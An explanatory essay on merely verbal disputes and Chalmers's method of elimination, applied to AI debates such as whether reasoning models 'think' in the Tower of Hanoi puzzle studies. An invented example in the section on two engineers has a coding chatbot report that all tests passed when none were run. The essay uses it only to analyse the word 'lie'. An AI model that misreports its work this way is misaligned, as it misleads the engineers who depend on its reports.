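# Merely verbal disputes and the method of elimination in arguments over the future of AI

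## What makes a dispute merely verbal

A verbal dispute is an apparent disagreement about facts that arises from a disagreement about what a word means. The best-known example comes from *Pragmatism* (1907), by the American philosopher William James. A squirrel clings to one side of a tree trunk while a man stands on the other side. The man walks around the tree, and the squirrel moves along the trunk so that it always stays between them. The dispute is about whether the man goes round the squirrel.

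James describes a group of people arguing over whether a man goes round a squirrel, and he ended the argument by distinguishing two senses of "go round". If the phrase means passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, then to the south, the west and the north again, the man plainly goes round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it, on its left and in front again, he plainly does not. "Make the distinction, and there is no occasion for any farther dispute," James told them. Nobody in the group had a false belief about where the man or the squirrel had been, so they had nothing left to argue about once they had two phrases in place of one.

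Philosophers study disputes like this partly because they suspect that many of their own are also merely verbal. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers observes that almost every philosophical dispute has been diagnosed as verbal at some point. He thinks questions of the form "What is X?", such as "What is knowledge?", "What is life?" and "What is free will?", are especially prone to this diagnosis.

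Similar questions are common in arguments about AI. Researchers disagree over whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, understand the text they process. They also disagree over whether AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, or one that calls for quite different expectations. A third disagreement is over whether takeoff will be fast. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world accelerate. The contested terms, the words that may be causing these disputes, are "understand", "normal" and "fast". It is not obvious in advance how much of each dispute would remain if everyone used these words in the same way.

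### Verbal, merely verbal, partly verbal, substantive

A dispute is wholly verbal when it arises entirely from a disagreement about a word. It is partly verbal when the parties understand a sentence differently and also disagree, because of a difference over facts or values, about whether it is true on one of those readings. A substantive dispute would continue even if the parties agreed on the meaning of every word in it. Chalmers also mentions in passing that two people can appear to agree on a sentence only because they understand it differently.

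"Merely" adds a further condition. A merely verbal dispute is a wholly verbal one in which nothing the parties care about depends on how the word is used. The condition matters because words sometimes carry consequences. New York charges a sales tax of nearly 9 percent on sandwiches, and a state tax bulletin lists burritos among them, an example that opens Kocurek, in *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*. Two people who argue over whether a burrito is a sandwich may agree on everything about how cooks make burritos. If they are legislators revising the tax, they still have something to argue about, namely how the word ought to be used, and philosophers call an argument of that sort a metalinguistic negotiation. (Usage varies. Kocurek keeps "merely verbal" for plain confusion, as when one person says that Bancroft went to the bank, thinking of money, and another denies it, thinking of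 a river.)

Whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal depends on what the people disputing it already agree about. Suppose two people agree that the man went round some animal, but one thinks it was a squirrel and the other a mouse. They can dispute James's sentence that the man went round the squirrel, and their dispute is substantive. The original dispute was verbal because the people having it already agreed about how the man and the squirrel had moved. Chalmers therefore distinguishes disputes partly by who is having them, and refuses to speak of a "verbal question" apart from any context. Similarly, a dispute over "Language models understand what they read" may be verbal between two researchers who agree about everything the models can do, but not between two who expect different test results.

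### From shared definitions to disagreement about meaning

Verbal disputes have turned out to be harder to define than to recognize. On a common proposal, a dispute over a sentence S is verbal if S is equivalent by definition to one sentence for the first party and to a different sentence for the second, and both parties agree about which of those two sentences are true. James's case fits this definition. Chalmers points out that the equivalence has to hold by definition, because necessary equivalence would be too loose a standard. All truths of mathematics are necessarily equivalent to one another, so a real quarrel over a theorem could then count as verbal.

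Passing this test is plausibly sufficient for a dispute to be verbal, but it isn't necessary. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael declares that the whale is a fish, though he knows that the naturalist Linnaeus disagrees because whales have lungs and warm blood, and other fish have neither. The two men need not disagree about whales. Ishmael uses "fish" for a kind of animal identified by its appearance and way of life, while Linnaeus uses it for a kind that is useful to science. But they might both be unable to define "fish", and the test requires definitions.

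Another proposal therefore looks at what people assert, whether or not they can define their terms. Philosophers call the content of an assertion a proposition. On this account, a dispute over a sentence S is verbal when the first party affirms S to assert one proposition, p, the second rejects S to deny a different proposition, q, and both accept that p is true and q is false.

This account works when each person means something different by a word, but most people usually mean whatever other speakers of the language mean. In Chalmers's version of the squirrel story, everyone in James's group defers to the wider community on the meaning of "go round", and the community has a single meaning for it. One side then asserts the proposition that the other denies, so one of them is wrong, but the dispute is just as pointless as it was before.

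*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) quotes a more everyday case from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on Earth. Guido, a native German speaker who is also fluent in English, replies that there are far fewer. He has assumed that the English "billion" (10⁹) translates the German "Billion" (10¹²). Because he is speaking English and means to use its words as English speakers do, he has asserted that fewer than 7 × 10⁹ people are alive, which is false, although he has no false belief about the world's population.

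Chalmers calls disputes that fit the distinct-propositions account narrowly verbal, and the wider family, which includes cases that don't fit it, broadly verbal. He sees no point in arguing over whether those other cases really count as verbal disputes. He works with the broad category because settling what the disputed word means settles the argument in every case in it. From here on, "verbal dispute" has this broad sense.

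Eli Hirsch, who thinks that many arguments in metaphysics are verbal, handles deference by imagining one community in which everyone uses language as Guido does and another in which everyone uses it as Fozzy does. In Guido's community "billion" would denote 10¹², and in Fozzy's 10⁹. On Hirsch's account the dispute is verbal if, on the correct interpretation of those two languages, each man would agree that what the other says is true in the other's language. Guido and Fozzy's dispute meets this condition. So does the dispute between the deferential squirrel-watchers, because placing each of them in a community that shares their usage removes the outside standard that made one of them wrong.

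People can also be wrong about a word without deferring to anyone. In an example from Chalmers, Sue said something false that she believed was true. A says that Sue did not lie. B says that she did, because B thinks any false statement is a lie, but B would agree with A after a moment's thought about what lying is. A and B agree about what Sue said, what she believed and how far she was to blame, so their dispute looks merely verbal, like the one about the squirrel. But B need not be deferring to anybody. B had the ordinary concept of lying and misapplied it. A whole community of people like B would have that concept too, so B's statement would be false even there. Hirsch's criterion therefore appears to classify the dispute as one about Sue rather than a merely verbal one.

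Chalmers instead defines a verbal dispute by what explains it, not by what the parties' words express. On his account, a dispute over a sentence S is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression T in S, and the dispute over S arises wholly in virtue of that disagreement. A and B disagree about Sue because they have different beliefs about what "lie" means, though B may never have put that belief into words. The definition also covers Guido and Ishmael, who has beliefs about the meaning of "fish" even if he cannot spell them out.

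Two terms in the definition need care. "Meaning" cannot be just the list of things a word applies to, because people who disagree over whether a man committed murder also disagree over whether "murderer" applies to him, and that does not make their dispute verbal. "In virtue of" has to be stronger than ordinary causation. If an argument about a word makes two colleagues hate each other, and they then contradict each other about everything out of spite, that argument caused their later disputes without making them verbal.

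Cohnitz raises two objections to the role that beliefs about meaning play here. Young children use words competently before they can make judgments about words, so it is implausible that every speaker has even tacit beliefs about meaning. And if deference fixes what Guido's sentences mean, it may also fix what his beliefs are about. Guido would then believe that "billion" means billion, just as Fozzy does, and there would be no disagreement about meaning to explain their dispute. The second objection seems more serious, because it makes the cases that defeated the narrow account a problem for the broad one too. Cohnitz responds by appealing to the meaning that an individual associates with a word, as shown by how that person would apply it to a wide range of imagined situations on ideal reflection.

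A critic might say that people disagree about what "go round" means because they disagree about which cases count as going round, not the reverse. Chalmers does not claim to know that this is wrong. He discusses an example from Timothy Williamson in which two logicians dispute the law of excluded middle (the principle that either a statement or its negation holds), apparently because they disagree about what "not" means, yet their dispute looks substantive. Chalmers replies that the dispute is plausibly verbal if they disagree only about how people in fact use "not", but that this is less clear if they disagree about which meanings the word could have at all.

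As a fallback, Chalmers offers a rougher gloss that does not require beliefs about meaning: a dispute is verbal if the parties, supposing they are reasonable, would agree about S once they agreed about the meaning of T. This also has exceptions, since agreeing about a word might put people in a cooperative mood and lead them to agree about other things. He ultimately uses the definition to point to a familiar phenomenon, which people recognize by its peculiar sort of pointlessness. But a dispute can be pointless without being verbal, such as one about whether the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi contain an odd or an even number of odd digits.

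### Different questions, different subject matter

According to Balcerak Jackson, a dispute is verbal when there is no single question that both parties accept and are trying to answer. James's companions were answering two questions, one about compass points and the other about the squirrel's front and back, and each mistook the other's answer for a wrong answer to their own question. This account explains verbal disputes by what goes wrong in the conversation, and it doesn't need a theory about the parties' hidden beliefs.

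Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, gives a similar definition. Two parties are having a merely verbal dispute if they are sincerely engaged in what looks like a dispute, do not disagree over its subject matter, and appear to disagree only because they use some relevant piece of language differently. The sincerity condition excludes actors performing an argument on stage. Cohnitz would add that the parties themselves must feel that they disagree. Some historians of philosophy hold that Rudolf Carnap and W. V. Quine agreed on how to answer questions about what exists, and differed only over whether to call the enterprise "ontology". If both men knew this, only onlookers thought there was a controversy between them, and Cohnitz does not want to call that a verbal dispute.

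The weak point in both accounts is the notion of a topic. Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, tests it on a story about a pub conversation on American election results that has split into two. Aidan says that Sanders won the election with 79.6 percent of the vote. Evan overhears from the other end of the table and says that it was 69.8 percent. Both figures are right, but Aidan is talking about the primary in Alaska and Evan about the one in Hawaii. Everyone will want to call this dispute merely verbal, but only because they can already see that it has two subject matters, and Jenkins gives no rule for telling a small shift in subject matter from a change to a different one. Miller replaces the notion of a topic with that of common ground, the set of propositions that the people in a conversation accept and take one another to accept. Both results were in the common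 ground, and each speaker failed to notice that the other was stating one of them.

Kocurek extends the worry by arguing that if anything can count as a topic, then Ishmael and Linnaeus share one, whether whales are fish, and give opposite answers to it. No dispute would then be verbal. The topic accounts therefore require an independent way to identify the question each party is asking. The natural way is to appeal to what each party means by the contested word, which is roughly where the earlier accounts began.

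### A merely verbal dispute can concern a real question

Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, argues that a dispute can be merely verbal even when there is something to find out, though people who call a dispute merely verbal often conclude that there wasn't. She treats lack of substance as a property of questions and sentences, and being merely verbal as a property of an exchange between people. A yes-or-no question lacks substance if it contains an expression with two equally good candidate meanings, and the answer is yes on one of them and no on the other. (The idea comes from Theodore Sider, for whom the better meaning is the one that matches a real division in the world; Knoll leaves open what makes a meaning good.) Her example is "Is the pope a bachelor?" The answer is yes if "bachelor" means an unmarried man, and no if it means an unmarried man who is eligible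 to marry. "Was Kant a bachelor?" has substance because the answer is yes on either meaning.

Knoll shows that a dispute can be merely verbal without the disputed sentence lacking substance, and that a sentence can lack substance without the dispute being merely verbal. Anna, a German speaker, says that one billion is 10⁶ because she has confused the English words "billion" and "million". Ben says that it is not. They agree on all the arithmetic, so their dispute is merely verbal, but its terms are about as precise as terms can be, and the question of whether a billion is 10⁶ has a good answer. In another example, Ada and Bertie both use "bachelor" to mean an unmarried man, but Bertie believes that the pope has a wife. When they dispute whether the pope is a bachelor, they really disagree, although the sentence they use lacks substance by Knoll's definition. If they instead agreed about the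 pope's situation and differed only in how they used the word, the dispute would be merely verbal and the sentence would still lack substance.

The two properties are still connected, but more weakly. When competent speakers use a word in two ways, that is some evidence that the language offers two equally good ways of using it. Knoll thinks this evidence is stronger in a debate that has gone on for years, because slips like Anna's are less likely to last. She also thinks that Hirsch has been describing a special case, in which each side speaks a language that describes the world as well as the other's does. In those disputes, the two properties do occur together.

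If two people arguing over whether language models understand turn out to have been talking past each other, the question each of them had in mind may still be substantive.

### Two engineers and a false statement

An invented case shows how far the definitions overlap. A coding chatbot reports that all the tests passed, but no tests were run. Two engineers, Ruth and Colin, agree that the report was false. After studying the network's internal activity, they also agree that nothing in it represented the fact that the tests had not run, and that the chatbot produced the sentence because such reports usually end that way. But Ruth says that the chatbot lied, and Colin says that it did not.

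Their quarrel could have come about in several ways. Ruth and Colin may each have their own fixed use of "lie", Ruth for any false statement presented as fact and Colin only for one the speaker believes is false. Or both may mean by "lie" whatever English speakers mean by it, and Ruth is mistaken about that meaning (assuming Colin's use is the ordinary English one). Or Ruth may have the ordinary concept but have applied it in haste, in which case she will take back what she said if asked about a passer-by who gives a tourist wrong directions in good faith.

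| Account of a verbal dispute | Each has a private definition | Both defer to ordinary English | Ruth spoke in haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different definitions | Verbal | Depends whose definition counts | Depends whose definition counts |
| Distinct propositions | Verbal | Not verbal | Not verbal |
| Imagined communities | Verbal | Verbal | Not verbal |
| Disagreement about meaning | Verbal | Verbal | Verbal |
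| Different questions or subject matter | Verbal | Depends how one describes the topic | Depends how one describes the topic |

Theorists disagree most about the middle column, which Kocurek's two formal accounts classify differently. Ruth and Colin both plan to use the word as everybody else does, but they have different beliefs about how everybody else uses it. Their dispute is verbal if classified by the resulting interpretations, but factual if classified by their plans, since a fact about English would settle it. Kocurek sees no need to choose between the accounts.

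Most of this makes no difference to an engineer writing an incident report. In all three versions, Ruth and Colin can leave out "lied", describe what the chatbot produced and what happened inside it, and sign the same report. The version does affect how they might end the argument. If they are using private definitions, there is nothing to look up, and they need only separate the two senses. If they defer to others about the word's meaning, a good dictionary would help. If Ruth spoke in haste, the tourist example is enough. The distinct-propositions account calls the dispute "not verbal" in two of the versions, and the imagined-communities account does so in one. That verdict could mislead somebody. A manager who took it at face value would wrongly record that the engineers disagree about the chatbot's behavior.

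Changing the facts of the case affects whether the dispute is merely verbal much more than changing the definitions does. If Ruth thinks the network carried a signal that the tests had not run, and Colin thinks it didn't, they have something to investigate, and their dispute is at most partly verbal. If company policy sends lies to a safety team and errors to the ordinary bug queue, the dispute over the word is still verbal, but no longer merely verbal. The verdicts in the table don't settle whether "Did the chatbot lie?" has substance in Knoll's sense, which depends on whether English favors one meaning of "lie" over its rivals when the speaker is a machine.

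Several writers have noted that the dispute over how to define "merely verbal dispute" could itself be merely verbal. Becker (2022), in *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, holds that the phrase covers two phenomena, talking past each other and not really disagreeing, that either can occur without the other, and that theorists who defend rival definitions are having a verbal dispute. Hirsch and Sider have argued for years over whether certain disputes in metaphysics are merely verbal, and Marsh, in *Is the Hirsch–Sider Dispute Merely Verbal?*, argues that their dispute is also merely verbal by Hirsch's own standard. Kocurek, in *Modeling Metadisputes*, shows that one can at least consistently hold that whether a dispute is verbal can itself be a matter of interpretation, because the same behavior may fit both the interpretation that the parties share meanings but differ in beliefs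 and the interpretation that they share beliefs but differ in meanings.

That last possibility is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. The example specifies what Ruth and Colin mean, but people in real disputes are often poor at saying what they mean by a word, and asking them for definitions may only start a second argument. In Chalmers's test, the parties don't have to define the contested term. They stop using it and see whether they can still find something to disagree about.

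## The method of elimination, step by step

Chalmers calls his test the method of elimination. Suppose two parties dispute a sentence S, and a term T in that sentence may be the cause. The method has three steps:

1. Bar the use of T.
2. Look for a sentence S′, in the vocabulary that remains, over which the parties disagree nonverbally. Their disagreement over S′ must also be part of their dispute over S.
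3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute over S is not wholly verbal, or there is at least a substantive dispute close by. If there is none, the dispute over S is wholly verbal.

The last rule has one exception, vocabulary exhaustion, in which the parties have a real disagreement but have barred every word that could state it. The residual disagreement is whatever they still disagree about once they stop using T.

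Two people who dispute whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree over whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, so their dispute is not wholly verbal. If the dispute is over whether Pluto is a planet, they may find that they agree about its size, its orbit and everything else about it once they give up the word "planet", in which case they were disputing only the word.

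If S′ contains a suspect word, the parties repeat the procedure with that word barred too. They can save time by giving up undisputed synonyms and related words at the start. In his lecture slides *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers also bars the parties from mentioning T, so that they can't go back to arguing about what "planet" means. If they agree on every relevant S′, they can drop the dispute, or continue it openly as one about a word if the word is what interests them. A failure to find disagreement is only as reliable as the search, since two people who give up after a minute may have missed a sentence they disagree about.

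### When one disagreement is part of another

The second step depends on what "part of" means. The natural reading is that the parties disagree over S partly in virtue of disagreeing over S′. But that requires a judgment about which of the two disagreements is more basic, and people may dispute this as well. Chalmers offers a test that is easier to use. The dispute over S′ is part of the dispute over S if two things hold:

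- if the parties came to agree that S′ is true, they would, if reasonable, agree that S is true;
- if they came to agree that S′ is false, they would, if reasonable, agree that S is false.

The sentence about the knife passes the test, given what else the two people are likely to accept about the case. The test has to run in both directions because one direction alone would let in sentences that don't divide them. If the two people agreed that a hidden camera had filmed Simpson committing the crime, their dispute would end. But if they agreed that there was no camera, they would go on disputing as before, so the camera was not what divided them.

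Read strictly, the two-way test is a little too demanding. Suppose that Ruth and Colin, the engineers who disputed whether a chatbot lied, each have their own definition of "lie" and also disagree about whether the network carried a signal indicating that the tests had not run. If they agreed that it did, Colin would accept that the chatbot lied. But if they agreed that it didn't, Ruth would still say that the chatbot lied, because she calls any false statement a lie. The sentence about the signal therefore fails the second half of the test, even though their dispute is partly about a fact. It meets the looser condition in the slides, which requires only that settling S′ go some way toward settling S.

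Other sentences pass the two-way test but shouldn't count. The people who dispute whether Pluto is a planet might disagree about whether astronomers should choose their terms to suit science, or about whether traditions deserve respect. If both of them accept the president of the astronomical society as the authority on the word, they might even disagree over who the president is. Settling any of these could settle whether Pluto is a planet, but only by first settling what "planet" means. Chalmers stipulates that a sentence connected to S in this way is not part of the original dispute. Without that rule, people could turn almost any verbal dispute into a substantive one by disagreeing about who has the authority to define the word. (The rule needs an exception for disputes that really are about language, such as one over the meaning of "meaning".)

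### Where the method goes wrong

Even with that rule, the method can find a substantive disagreement behind a dispute that is wholly verbal. Chalmers describes such a case in symbols, with two people called Jo and Mo. In a version about AI, Jo says a chatbot is reliable and Mo says it isn't. Jo calls a chatbot reliable if at least 80 percent of its answers are right, while Mo requires 99 percent. Both estimate that 90 percent of this chatbot's answers are right, so their dispute comes entirely from how they use the word "reliable".

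But Jo and Mo also disagree about whether the company checks the answers against a database before users see them. Jo believes it does, and thinks the chatbot would otherwise score below 80 percent. Mo believes it doesn't, and thinks the chatbot would score above 99 percent if it did. If they agreed that the company checks the answers, Mo would raise the estimate and call the chatbot reliable. If they agreed that it doesn't, Jo would lower the estimate and stop calling the chatbot reliable. Either way their dispute would end, so the sentence about the database passes the test.

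This doesn't trouble Chalmers much. Such cases are uncommon, because the parties have to disagree both about a fact and about what that fact is evidence for. The method also does Jo and Mo no harm, since it leads them to a real question about the database. In any case, he presents the method as a heuristic. It couldn't define a verbal dispute, because step 2 already relies on the notion of disagreeing nonverbally. But people can use it to decide unclear cases on the basis of clear ones.

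### The subscript gambit

Questions of the form "What is X?" allow a special version of the method, which Chalmers calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one party says "X is this" and the other says "X is that". They stop using the term X and introduce two new terms, X₁ and X₂, one for each answer. They then look for a disagreement they can state in the new terms.

His main example is free will. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists hold that people could have free will even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny it. Suppose a compatibilist says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and an incompatibilist says it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. Call the first freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. They may now disagree over "Freedom₂ is required for moral responsibility" or "Freedom₁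 is what we truly value", in which case their dispute is substantive and they have a clearer version of it. If they instead agree that freedom₁ brings a watered-down kind of moral responsibility, that it is somewhat valuable, and that freedom₂ would be more valuable still, they were probably disagreeing only about the word "freedom".

The result depends on the disputants. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and his son Galen disagree substantively about moral responsibility, while J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may agree about responsibility and differ over what "free will" requires. Others in the debate care most about whether a person could have done otherwise, so they would need a different S′.

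After these steps, people sometimes protest that they still disagree about whether *freedom* is freedom₁ or freedom₂. Chalmers replies that the only questions left are which of the two best fits how a community uses the word and which best fits the concept people ordinarily think with. Linguists and psychologists can study both. A prize that pays out only if James's man goes round the squirrel would give such a question practical importance, but the judges would still settle it by looking into usage. A dispute over the exact position of one particle is usually just as pointless, but it would matter if the path of an asteroid heading for the Earth depended on that position, and studying how people use words could not settle it.

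### Turing's question and Yudkowsky's taboo

Alan Turing did something similar in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He began with the question "Can machines think?" and said that if the answer depended on the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think", one might as well take an opinion poll. He replaced it with a question about a party game, phrased in what he called relatively unambiguous words. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

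Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, turned the idea into general advice in *Taboo Your Words* (2008). The name comes from a party game in which players describe a word such as "baseball" without using it or closely related words. His example is the dispute over whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. Without the word "sound", one person says that the tree produces acoustic vibrations and the other says that it produces no auditory experience, so they don't disagree. In disputes about free will, he advises people to give up not only that term but also words such as "choose", "decide" and "responsible". He warns against replacing the old word with a new one that means the same thing, and asks people to describe what they would observe and how the thing in question works inside. The subscript gambit does invent new words, but each comes with a definition that anyone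 can substitute for it.

A common objection is that replacing a question changes the subject. Turing expected this, and wrote that he couldn't abandon the original question altogether because opinions would differ on whether his substitution was appropriate. He also considered that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking, but do badly at the imitation game because it was so unlike a human.

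Chalmers answers that S′ has to capture only part of what the parties disagree about, and they can run the method again to look for other parts. Requiring S′ to paraphrase S would bring back the need for definitions, which the method was supposed to avoid. The two-way test shows when the objection is right. Suppose two people dispute whether a machine thinks because one expects it to fool the interrogator and the other doesn't. Turing's question is then part of their dispute. If both expect it to fool the interrogator, but one holds that nothing can think without being conscious, Turing's question isn't part of their dispute, and they need a different S′. The objection therefore works against a particular replacement for particular people. Someone who objects to every replacement still has to try to say what the replacements leave out.

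### "The Illusion of Thinking" without "reason" or "think"

A quarrel that began in June 2025 shows how the method works on a dispute about AI. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested large reasoning models, which are language models that write out long intermediate work before they answer. The team, at Apple, used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg is free for use along the way.
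- **Checker Jumping:** make two rows of checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping, without moving any checker backward.
- **River Crossing:** get pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

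The researchers could make each puzzle harder while keeping its rules the same. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. The models had to list every move, a simulator checked the list, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure. The researchers analyzed 25 attempts by each model at each size.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, around seven or eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that size, the models also began to write less intermediate work, although they were well below their output limit. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

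Within days, Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment written mostly by the language model Claude Opus. He argued that the experiments mainly revealed flaws in their own design. A model can produce only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in one answer, so a long enough list of moves won't fit. Some models had stopped their lists early with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Some of the River Crossing puzzles also had no solution. In the few trials he ran, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

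The point about River Crossing is a matter of arithmetic. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 replication paper, states that a puzzle with N pairs and a boat for k people is solvable only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Six pairs therefore can't cross in a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They point out that the models were already failing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

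To apply the method, both sides have to stop using "reason", "think" and related phrases such as "genuine understanding". They then agree about a good deal. Both accept that the models' lists of moves go wrong at around eight disks. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and he concedes that the collapse comes well before that. Neither side denies that the models can write a program for the puzzle, since Shojaee and colleagues expect that standard solutions were in the training data. But at least three disagreements remain, and experiments bear on all of them.

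One disagreement is whether the models made mistakes or chose to stop. Lawsen suggests that they misjudge how much room they have and cut their lists of moves short. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023 with 10 disks, and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. Cutting a list short doesn't produce illegal moves, so the evidence favors mistakes, even if some models also stopped early.

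Another disagreement is about whether the models lacked a method for solving the puzzle or had one but carried it out badly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, think separating planning from execution could settle much of the quarrel. They argue that the models must have known the plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this with a 10-disk version of the puzzle. The prompt gave a simple rule for picking the disk to move at each step, but accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. The decline fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate.

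On a list this long, even a small chance of error on each move greatly reduces the chance of getting the whole list right. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole list right with probability p raised to the number of moves. The table uses this formula and Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect list at 99% per move | Chance at 99.9% per move |
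|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Under 0.001% | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

A sudden collapse in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what a model is doing. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, hypothesized that accuracy would decline gradually if models were really reasoning and abruptly if they were matching patterns. But under the formula above, which appears in the same paper, a constant rate of small slips also produces an abrupt decline.

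A constant error rate per move doesn't explain all the results. A model that solved the five-disk puzzle (31 moves) 95 percent of the time would, at the same error rate, solve the eight-disk puzzle (255 moves) about 66 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to perfect with five disks and close to zero with eight. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got past move 100 with 10. Accumulated slips can hardly explain the failures on River Crossing, where it typically went wrong at about the fourth of 11 moves. The models probably had no good method for that puzzle, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that they had seen few examples of it in training. On the Tower of Hanoi, they seem to have had a method but executed it badly.

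The third disagreement is about what failure at listing moves predicts. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools such as programming environments because they wanted to test the models' own step-by-step work. They asked how anyone could expect a model that can't reliably perform such steps to write complex code. Without the word "reason", this becomes a prediction that models that fail to list long sequences of moves themselves will also fail to write programs that carry them out. Lawsen's small test with 15 disks counts against this prediction, and later experiments have given stronger evidence against it.

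The remaining disagreement is about the word "reasoning", so the original dispute was partly verbal. Let reasoning₁ be carrying out a long series of steps correctly without tools, and reasoning₂ be finding a procedure that solves the problem. Shojaee and colleagues count executing logical steps as reasoning, and say that tools improve a model's scores but not its reasoning. Lawsen counts finding the procedure as reasoning and calls the rest typing. Both could accept that the 2025 models were easily good enough at reasoning₂ for the Tower of Hanoi but began to fail at reasoning₁ at about eight disks. Similarly, *A model of errors in transformers* attributes the collapse to accumulated errors and denies that it is a failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues could accept every measurement in that paper and still call the collapse a failure of reasoning.

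### How later models do

Later models can carry out longer sequences without tools. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as they looked up one word after another. The task requires no planning. GPT-5 could perform more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. Utsho and colleagues report that GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed stable on River Crossing at difficulties where weaker models collapsed. On the Tower of Hanoi, four of their six models had collapsed by the fourth difficulty level. Their results are hard to compare with Apple's because their paper describes difficulty mainly by level, not by number of disks or pairs.

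The most direct test of the prediction about code used a different task. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) built hidden formulas from many logical terms. They gave a model the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and asked it to work out the next term. The model had to cancel the effect of the known terms, so the calculation grew longer as the number of known terms (the depth) increased. A random guess had a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

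The test used two models from 2026, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, which newer releases have since overtaken. Without tools, Sol got 10 out of 10 at a depth of 15, and Opus got 6 out of 10. At 127, each got 3 out of 100, and at 255, Sol got one and Opus none. When the models could write and run code, Sol got 50 out of 50 at a depth of 127, and Opus got 49 out of 50. At 255, Sol got 44 of the 46 attempts that finished, and Opus got 49 out of 50. Models that almost always failed at these depths without tools could therefore write the programs they needed, which contradicts the prediction, at least for this task.

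Koplow and colleagues also tested whether having the right program was enough. They left smaller models with a program that had just worked and its output, gave them new data, and told them they could no longer run code. Accuracy fell to less than half a percent, and three chances to revise the answer didn't help. The models had a procedure but couldn't carry it out, so a model can have one of the two abilities that "reason" covered in 2025 without having the other.

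A long calculation can succeed even when a language model makes every move. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves and had separate runs of a model vote on each one. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Anyone who asks whether it reasoned must first decide whether the word applies to one run of the model or to the whole system.

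## Words that may be impossible to eliminate

The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* was easy to restate without the word "reason" because both sides could talk about other things, such as error rates and computer programs. Barring some other words can leave speakers unable to state a real disagreement. This is called vocabulary exhaustion, and it is the method's one exception. Chalmers imagines a language whose only predicate is "tall". Its speakers may really disagree about whether somebody is tall, but they can't say so without that word. Similarly, if a language's only moral word were "good", barring it would prevent speakers from stating their moral disputes without settling any of them.

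English is much richer than these languages, and Chalmers thinks that in English exhaustion only affects words for especially basic concepts. But some philosophers think the method also gives wrong results for words that name real kinds of thing, such as "water" or perhaps "intelligence". On their view, two people can agree about everything they can say without the word and still have a factual disagreement about what the thing is.

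### "Ought", "conscious" and "exist"

Suppose a Kantian and a consequentialist disagree about whether an act was right. The Kantian calls an act right if it respects certain duties, and the consequentialist calls it right if it has the best results. They stop using the word "right" and call the two properties right₁ and right₂. They agree about which acts have which property, but they may still disagree about whether people ought always to do what is right₁. Since "ought" means nearly the same as "right", they replace it with ought₁ and ought₂. Once they have given up every moral word, they agree about everything they can still say about the act, including who promised what and who got hurt, but neither has persuaded the other.

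The same thing can happen to people who disagree about whether mice are conscious. If they stop using the word "conscious", they can still ask whether mice have experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, but these are other ways of asking the same question. If they give up those phrases too, they may agree about everything that is left, such as how mice behave and how their brains work.

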